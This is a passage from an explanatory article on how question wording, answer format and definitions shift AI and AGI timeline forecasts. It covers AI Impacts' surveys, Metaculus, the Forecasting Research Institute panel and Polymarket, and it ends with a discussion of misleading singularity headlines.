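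In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that the word "occupation" makes people think of physical work, while "task" does not. The survey contains some evidence against this. Respondents in the occupations group had to name a job that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. These jobs generally involve little physical work. Their other suggestion, that some respondents ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would actually replace people, is more plausible, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an event in the economy.

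The order of the questions may matter most. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for a job they had named themselves as especially hard to automate. Someone who has just given a date for the hardest job they can think of is unlikely to give an earlier one for all jobs. The HLMI group was not reminded of hard jobs and may have pictured typical tasks. So far, the experiment shows that the block of questions as a whole made the difference, but not which part of it. AI Impacts could test the effect of order by asking about the same jobs before the question on tasks.

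A second random split in the same survey is easier to interpret. Half of the HLMI group named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half read the same definition but gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The forecast time to a 50% chance was 17 years with the first format and 34 with the second, so changing only the answer format doubled it.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations has appeared in every survey in the series, starting with the one reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The fourth survey, which AI Impacts announced as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the survey's forecast dates for both tasks and occupations in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

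| Survey taken | Even chance, all tasks | Even chance, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between the second and third surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for all tasks became 13 years earlier. In the 2023 survey, the choice of question shifted the date by more than five times as much. The newest figures are older than they look, because researchers gave their answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample.

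Wording doesn't always matter this much. In its *FAQ* on the surveys, AI Impacts notes that four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction produced similar answers in 2023. The median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. That is a twofold difference, but the answers were still far closer than the two dates.

### One abbreviation, several standards

Other researchers have used "HLMI" for easier standards. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the median respondent gave an even chance of such a machine by about 2040 to 2050. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stands for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that together outperform the median paid worker at more than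 90% of economically relevant tasks.

Even specialists mix up these definitions. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports the 69-year gap but gives HLMI the "most human professions" definition. The gap is surprising because both groups were asked when machines would beat human workers at everything. From the review's definition, a reader would conclude that the researchers had sensibly expected an easy milestone decades before a hard one.

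### Metaculus's two tests

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, avoids some of this vagueness by listing the tests a system must pass. It has separate questions about the first "weakly general AI" and the first "general AI system". In both, a single unified system has to pass every test, so a developer can't qualify by combining specialised programs. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out the tests for the weak version.

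| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require knowledge of the world | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
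| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions |
| Median forecast on 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

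Neither list is a definition of AGI in the usual sense. A system could do most office work better than the people now paid for it and still not meet the weak version because nobody had tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version also requires a robot, which many definitions of AGI leave out. The four-year gap between the medians may therefore depend more on how long forecasters expect robotics to take than on what they expect of general intelligence.

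Metaculus also doesn't assign its users to a question at random, as AI Impacts did in its experiment. About 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other, but they weren't necessarily the same people.

### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May that used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

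Assuming that this would happen before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The median estimate of the chance that it would happen before 2100 was 80% in both groups. For an expert who held all the median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would therefore be half of 80%, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts' estimate for a 75% chance was 2065, which makes 60% overall. Such an expert would reach an even chance in the late 2050s.

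Moreover, the panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists. They might agree late because they distrust a company's tests, or early because a launch impresses them. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute corrected a report that had presented forecasts of panellists' opinions as probabilities of the events themselves. The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI progress has most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The chance that progress will be rapid could be much higher or lower than 23%.

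A footnote in the post with the 2050 date also paraphrases the definition as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from Level 3 to superintelligence on Morris and colleagues' scale. Anyone who quoted the footnote would report a date for something much harder than the panel had considered.

### Betting on an announcement

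Some forecasts are only about what a company will say. Polymarket, a betting site, has offered a contract on whether OpenAI would announce before 2027 that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI could make that announcement without building anything new, or build a system that met its Charter's definition and never announce it.

The price of such a contract depends on OpenAI's incentives as well as its technology. For example, announcing AGI had fewer drawbacks for OpenAI after the Microsoft clause ended in April 2026, even though that change didn't improve any model. Someone who was sure that Astra was AGI might still have lost the bet, because Greg Brockman gave only his personal opinion at the launch. The rules on who speaks for the company could matter more than Astra's abilities. The price therefore doesn't measure the probability that AGI will exist by the deadline.

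### Comparing dates from different sources

Metaculus's date for general AI is about eighteen years earlier than the expert panel's, but nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to the definitions. Neither definition is clearly harder to meet, since Metaculus's requires a robot, while the panel's requires a system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every desk occupation at a limited price. The two groups of forecasters also differ, and those on Metaculus can update their forecasts whenever a new model appears.

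The panel may also be too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. That expert had predicted a best score of 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Doing well on a benchmark isn't the same as doing a job, so this doesn't show that the 2050 forecast is wrong, but it is a reason to suspect that part of the gap isn't due to wording.

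Matching dates can also mislead. The superforecasters and the AI researchers both gave 2047, but the researchers were forecasting machines that could also do physical work, and their date didn't assume that such machines would arrive before 2100.

Asking the same people about two terms rules out differences between respondents, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording as random assignment does, because people can see both questions and adjust their answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small example, a survey of 103 AI researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey defined AGI loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Only 5.9% said the same of superintelligence. So at least some researchers distinguish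 the two terms when a survey defines both.

### A headline about 2047

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that by 2047, if science continued undisturbed, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This forecast was not about the singularity, so a newspaper headline such as "Singularity by 2047, say AI experts" would misreport it, as well as leaving out the odds and the condition. Because the dates are so close, readers might also mistake the forecast for independent confirmation of Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045.

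In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Someone who accepted these figures and an even chance of HLMI by 2047 would put the chance of vastly better machines by that year below 30%, because even a full thirty years after HLMI would give only 60% of 50%. The chance of superintelligence should be lower still, since the question also counted machines that were only vastly cheaper. A singularity in Vinge's sense would also require superintelligent machines to drive events and the old ways of forecasting to fail.

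An accurate headline would be something like "AI researchers give even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047". A headline based on the same survey's answers about occupations could give the year as 2116 with as much justification.
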